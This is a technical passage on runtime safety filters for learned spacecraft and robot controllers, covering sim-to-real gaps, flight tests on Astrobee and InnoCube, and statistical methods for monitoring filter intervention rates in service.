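The filter's model of the spacecraft can also be wrong. Suppose a switching filter enforces only the collision constraint from the inspection studies, with a minimum distance of 10 m and an assumed deceleration of 0.078 m/s². A fault then halves the real deceleration, but the filter still uses the old value. At 3.2 m/s, the deputy now needs 131 m to stop, so it has to start braking 141 m from the chief. The filter calculates a braking distance of 66 m, so it doesn't intervene until the deputy is 76 m away. It then brakes as hard as it can, but the deputy still crosses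 the 10 m boundary at about 2.3 m/s. For the 20 seconds before braking starts, the log shows no more interventions than it did in simulation, although the deputy can no longer stop in time. If the thrusters were stronger than the model assumes, the filter would intervene too early, and the intervention rate would rise without any added danger.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the filter that intervened less often allowed more failures. In a simulated task in which a robot plucks out blocks, a policy trained by imitation failed in 44% of episodes without a filter. One filter acted on 9.3% of timesteps, and 51% of episodes failed. Another, which accounted for uncertainty in its model's predictions, acted on 37.6% of timesteps and cut failures to 15%, although it left 28% of episodes unfinished.

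Simulators can also make a filtered system look worse than it is. *VLPSA* (2026) describes robot simulations in which the shapes used to detect contact extended beyond the visible objects. Of the recorded collisions, 89% involved real penetration when the policy ran without its filter, but only 41% did with it. Docking simulations may have a similar problem in the last meter, where small errors in shape determine whether two spacecraft touch.

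### Quadrotors in place of spacecraft

In their 2024 quadrotor experiments, Dunlap and colleagues tested spacecraft policies and a filter with real measurements. A quadrotor traced a scaled-down version of an inspecting deputy's path while motion-capture cameras measured its position and speed. Five of the six experiments used learned policies trained without a filter. The sixth used a conventional controller that steered straight at the chief, to check that the filter would prevent a collision.

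The researchers first ran all six experiments in open loop. The policy and filter received exact states from a simulation, and the quadrotor followed the resulting path. They then repeated three of the experiments in closed loop, where the policy and filter received the quadrotor's measured state instead.

| Experiment | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, filter off | Nearly circular orbit; almost all points inspected | Thrust chattered; the path drifted toward a wall, where the laboratory filter stepped in |
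| Controller aimed at the chief, filter on | Simulated deputy stayed 10 m away; the quadrotor entered the unsafe set | Simulated and measured positions both entered the unsafe set |
| Same learned policy, filter on | Frequent speed-limit interventions; some points left uninspected | Noisy path close to a wall, where the laboratory filter stepped in |

The second row shows that an open-loop log can be clean even when the quadrotor crosses the boundary. The filter kept the simulated deputy in the safe set but received no information about the quadrotor. In closed loop, the filter received the measured state and still could not prevent a violation, though it did stop the deputy from going much further past the boundary. Outside the safe set, the margin *h* is negative, so the barrier condition requires the margin to grow, which pushes the vehicle back toward the boundary. Dunlap and colleagues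 suggest using a robust barrier function, which includes an allowance for disturbances.

In the open-loop run with the filter on, the speed-limit interventions moved the deputy into a slightly smaller orbit. The deputy used 10 m/s less Δ*V* than it did under the same policy without the filter, but it no longer inspected every point. The interventions changed the states the policy encountered as well as its commands, because it had never experienced these corrections in training.

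The scaling makes it hard to say how much a policy would chatter in orbit. In these three experiments, 1 m in the laboratory stood for 65 m in space, and 1 s stood for 10 s. A measurement error of 1 cm therefore became 0.65 m, and an error of 1 cm/s became 0.065 m/s, more than a quarter of the docking speed limit at 20 m. Navigation sensors in orbit could have larger or smaller errors. The experiments are good evidence that noise can change a policy's behavior, but they don't predict an intervention rate in orbit, and the paper gives no such rates for either kind of run.

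### Learned controllers in flight

Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm wide, that moves inside the International Space Station using electric fans. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO policy to replace its usual motion controller. Training started with an easy movement and gradually varied the goal and the robot's mass. In simulation, the policy reached its goal to within 10 cm and 20 degrees in 92% of attempts. A policy trained without the gradual increase in difficulty succeeded in less than 10%.

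*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart et al., 2025) describes the flight on May 27, 2025. The policy attempted eight maneuvers in about seven minutes, and the only reported failure was its first attempt to redock. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, the robot's software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. The researchers could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position.

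The researchers also compared undocking in simulation with undocking on the station. In simulation, the policy slightly overshot its target, which was 0.5 m away. On the station, it stopped short of the target but within the allowed error.

The one failure in eight flight attempts is consistent with the simulated success rate of 92%, but it is only weak evidence for it. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight attempts is 49%. A far worse policy could also have produced this result, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 47%. The switch to the standard controller was effectively an intervention, but neither paper reports how often it happened in simulation, so the two can't be compared.

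Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, report more detailed measurements from the satellite InnoCube. They trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the 4.2 kg satellite using its three reaction wheels, motor-driven wheels that rotate the satellite when they speed up or slow down. An early version first controlled the satellite on October 30, 2025. On December 17, the final version made seven turns in a row, all but the first from the same starting orientation. The table shows how many seconds the satellite took on each turn to settle within 1 degree of its target on every axis.

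| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 | 66 |
| In simulation | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 34 |

In another test, six different turns averaged 87 seconds in orbit and 50 in simulation, although one was faster in orbit. Much of the difference probably came from two reaction wheel faults that the simulator did not include. The wheels could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after starting, and they sometimes stopped responding at low speeds. Once settled, the satellite pointed about as accurately as it had in simulation.

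An independent monitor, the Safety Cage, would have shut down the policy if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis or exceeded other limits. It never intervened in the 13 turns of the two tests, but the upper bound on the shutdown rate is still 21% per turn, even if the turns were independent. The policy had also trained with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the monitor's limit, so a low count was to be expected. The count appears to cover only shutdowns. Separate limits on wheel torque and speed clipped the policy's commands, and the paper does not report how often.

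The monitor compared measurements with fixed limits, so a poor model of the wheels could not have prevented it from intervening. But it had no rule about slow turns, and it never intervened even though the turns took nearly twice as long as in simulation.

The Safety Cage's fallback is to stop issuing commands. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that this relied on InnoCube generating enough power while tumbling. A robot in contact with something may need to hold its position or retreat instead. A deputy close to its chief would also need a different fallback, because it could drift into a collision if it went idle.

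Other flights followed in 2026. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports a test of an AI pilot on a satellite in low Earth orbit. Darth Sahara's *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* (2026) reports that a neural network controlled the orientation of a US military satellite. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses another flight test as its case study. The controller in that test grew out of the Air Force program described earlier and used waypoints, intermediate positions for the spacecraft to reach.

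No published spacecraft study appears to report intervention rates for the same policy and filter in both simulation and flight. The best available evidence on how the two rates relate comes from ground vehicles and robots.

### When the vehicle changes but the filter does not

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens when a vehicle's physical properties change after training. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The filter required the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance:

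$$\text{braking distance} = \frac{m\,v^2}{2F_b}$$

Here *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* is its speed toward the obstacle and *F*<sub>b</sub> is its maximum braking force. The researchers trained five policies with the filter on, a mass of 1, and a maximum force of 2 for both braking and accelerating. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and each maximum force from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran every policy for 100 episodes at each setting.

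When the filter kept its old values, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle, as the formula predicts. Halving the braking force doubles the braking distance, so a filter with the old value lets the vehicle come too close. Updating the filter's values eliminated the collisions at every setting, without any change to the policies.

After the update, the corrected filter had to act earlier when the brakes were weaker, and it intervened more often. When the brakes were stronger, it let the vehicle get closer to obstacles, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. A higher intervention rate after an update can therefore mean that the filter is working properly again.

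A higher intervention rate did not always accompany worse performance. Lighter vehicles and those that could accelerate harder triggered more interventions, but they earned similar or better rewards and reached the goal about as often or more often. Stolz and colleagues found that median reward was a better indicator of poor performance, though they caution that a policy can earn a high reward in unintended ways. They recommend combining several measures.

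They also tried adapting the policies to the updated filter, either with brief extra training or by retraining from scratch. Both helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference at most other settings. The researchers attribute the limited benefit partly to the simplicity of their vehicle and expect larger effects in more complex systems. Updating the filter was also easy in their experiment because they gave it the exact new values. A spacecraft team would have to notice that a thruster had weakened and then measure by how much.

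### New surroundings and the ranking of policies

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) changed the surroundings instead of the vehicle. They trained a four-legged robot to cross a simulated area with obstacles. A filter predicted whether the robot could still stop safely and corrected commands that would leave it too little room to do so. On the training maps, the robot succeeded in 99.7% of episodes with the filter on and 95.1% with it off.

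The tests then moved to three new maps. The first had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of different sizes and even tighter gaps. With the filter on, success fell from 98.8% on the first map to 88.6% on the second and 61.4% on the third. Every failed episode ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The filter's mathematical safety guarantee applied to a simplified model that acted continuously, not to the more complicated robot.

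In a further experiment, removing from training the reward term that discouraged corrections by the filter lowered success slightly on the first map, from 98.8% to 95.6%, but raised it to 94.4% on the second and 76.2% on the third. Training a policy to need few corrections can therefore make it less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. An evaluator who tested only on the first map would have chosen the version that did worse on the other two.

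Cinun and Hu also tested five methods on two real courses, running each method 30 times per course. The table compares success rates in simulation and on the real robot.

| Method | Simulated map 1 | Simulated map 2 | Simulated map 3 | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| CBF-CF | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
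| CBF-RL | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| SAC without a filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |

Success rates in simulation predicted real success rates poorly. CBF-RL succeeded in 31% to 61% of simulated episodes, but in 63% of trials on one real course and in none on the other. A simulator can still help in choosing between policies if it ranks them correctly.

Robotics researchers measure this with the mean maximum rank violation. If policy *i* has success rate *S<sub>i</sub>* in simulation and *R<sub>i</sub>* in reality, then for *N* policies

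$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator misranked against it. It then averages these differences across all policies. Zero means that the simulator made no ranking errors. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the measure gives little weight to ranking errors between policies that perform almost equally well in reality.

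Simulated maps 1 and 2 rank the five methods in the same order, so both have an average violation of 4.0 percentage points for the first real course and 1.4 for the second. These violations are small, given that each real success rate comes from 30 trials and is uncertain by up to about 9 points. Simulated map 3, the hardest, has violations of 21 and 8 points, mainly because SEA-Nav failed every time on that map but did reasonably well on the first real course.

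Comparisons between filters can also carry over from simulation to hardware. Römer and colleagues found that their path-keeping filter achieved 51% higher task success than a barrier-function filter in simulation, and 37% higher on a real robot sorting objects.

These are all success rates. To find out whether simulation ranks spacecraft policies correctly by intervention rate, a team could fly several policies with the same filter and use intervention rates in place of *S* and *R*. Ground tests with realistic sensors would be a much cheaper way to start.

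### Monitoring the rate in service

Once a spacecraft is operating, the team can compare its intervention rate with a baseline. Suppose the baseline is 2 interventions per 100 approaches. The team counts each approach with at least one intervention as a single event. If events are independent and the rate has not changed, the number in 100 approaches roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The chance of 7 or more is

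$$P(X\ge 7) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{6}\frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!} \approx 0.5\%$$

Seven events are therefore a good reason to investigate, but waiting for seven is a slow way to detect a problem. If the true rate has tripled to 6 per 100 approaches, the chance of seeing seven or more events in the next 100 is only 39%. At 10 per 100, the chance is 87%.

The baseline also needs enough data. Suppose it comes from only 100 earlier approaches with 2 events, and the next 100 approaches have 7. The comparison is then much weaker, because even if the rate never changed, there is a 9% chance that at least seven of the nine events would fall in the second period. A simulated baseline can draw on thousands of runs, but it may be wrong for the reasons above. The team should replace it with a baseline from supervised flights as soon as it has enough of them.

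A cumulative sum can detect a lasting increase sooner than separate blocks of 100. To look for a rise from 2 to 6 per 100, the team updates this score after each approach:

$$S_n = \max\big(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n \ln 3 - 0.04\big)$$

Here *x<sub>n</sub>* is 1 if the approach had an intervention and 0 otherwise. An intervention adds about 1.1 to the score, and about 27 approaches without one cancel that out. The team investigates when the score passes a threshold, which it can set by simulating how often false alarms would occur.

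A falling intervention rate also deserves attention, because the filter may have stopped detecting danger. If the rate is still at a baseline of 2 interventions per 100 approaches, the chance of seeing none in 100 approaches is 14%, so such a run is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. The chance of seeing none in 250 approaches is only 0.7%.

Few spacecraft will make that many approaches. One that docks every week would take almost two years to complete 100. Measurements available from every flight, such as the smallest safety margin, the time to complete a maneuver and the fuel used, can reveal a change much sooner. On InnoCube, settling time revealed a difference from simulation within a few turns.

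When the intervention rate changes, the team should first check that the count still measures the same thing. A software update may have changed the tolerance, the filter's settings or its update rate, or the mix of approaches may have shifted.

The team can next check whether the filter has the right information by comparing the state it uses with an independent measurement, and the spacecraft's response with the filter's prediction. A 1 N push for one second should change the speed of a 12 kg deputy by 0.083 m/s. If the average change is only 0.042 m/s, the thruster is delivering half the expected force. With random errors of 0.05 m/s in each speed reading, about 26 such pushes would be enough to detect the difference reliably. This check works even if the filter never intervenes, so it can catch a filter that stays inactive because its model is wrong.

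Flying a familiar controller under the same conditions helps distinguish a problem with the spacecraft from a problem with the policy. Djebko and colleagues repeated their turns with InnoCube's standard controller, which settled within 1 degree in only three of seven turns.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The mix of approaches changed, but the rate for each type did not | Adjust the baseline |
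| The filter's state disagrees with an independent measurement | Pause approaches until the sensor or its calibration is fixed |
| The spacecraft responds differently from the filter's prediction | Update the filter's model and repeat the tests with the filter on and off |
| The filter is correct, but the policy makes more unsafe proposals or performs its task worse | Retrain with the new conditions included |
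| The spacecraft broke a safety rule with the filter on, or the cause is unknown | Stop using the policy near other spacecraft |

Retuning the filter is appropriate when measurements show that its model or its allowance for noise is wrong. Loosening it just to lower the intervention count is a mistake, because the policy would behave the same and the spacecraft would have less protection. Retraining takes longer and produces a new policy, which needs its own tests and baseline. Stolz and colleagues found that updating the filter may be enough.

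If the team confirms even once that the spacecraft brakes more weakly than the filter assumes, it should stop without waiting for seven interventions, because every approach depends on that assumption. The team also needs a plan for stopping that suits the spacecraft's position. A deputy near its chief needs a conventional controller that can take it to a safe parking orbit, and that controller must also use the corrected thruster strength.
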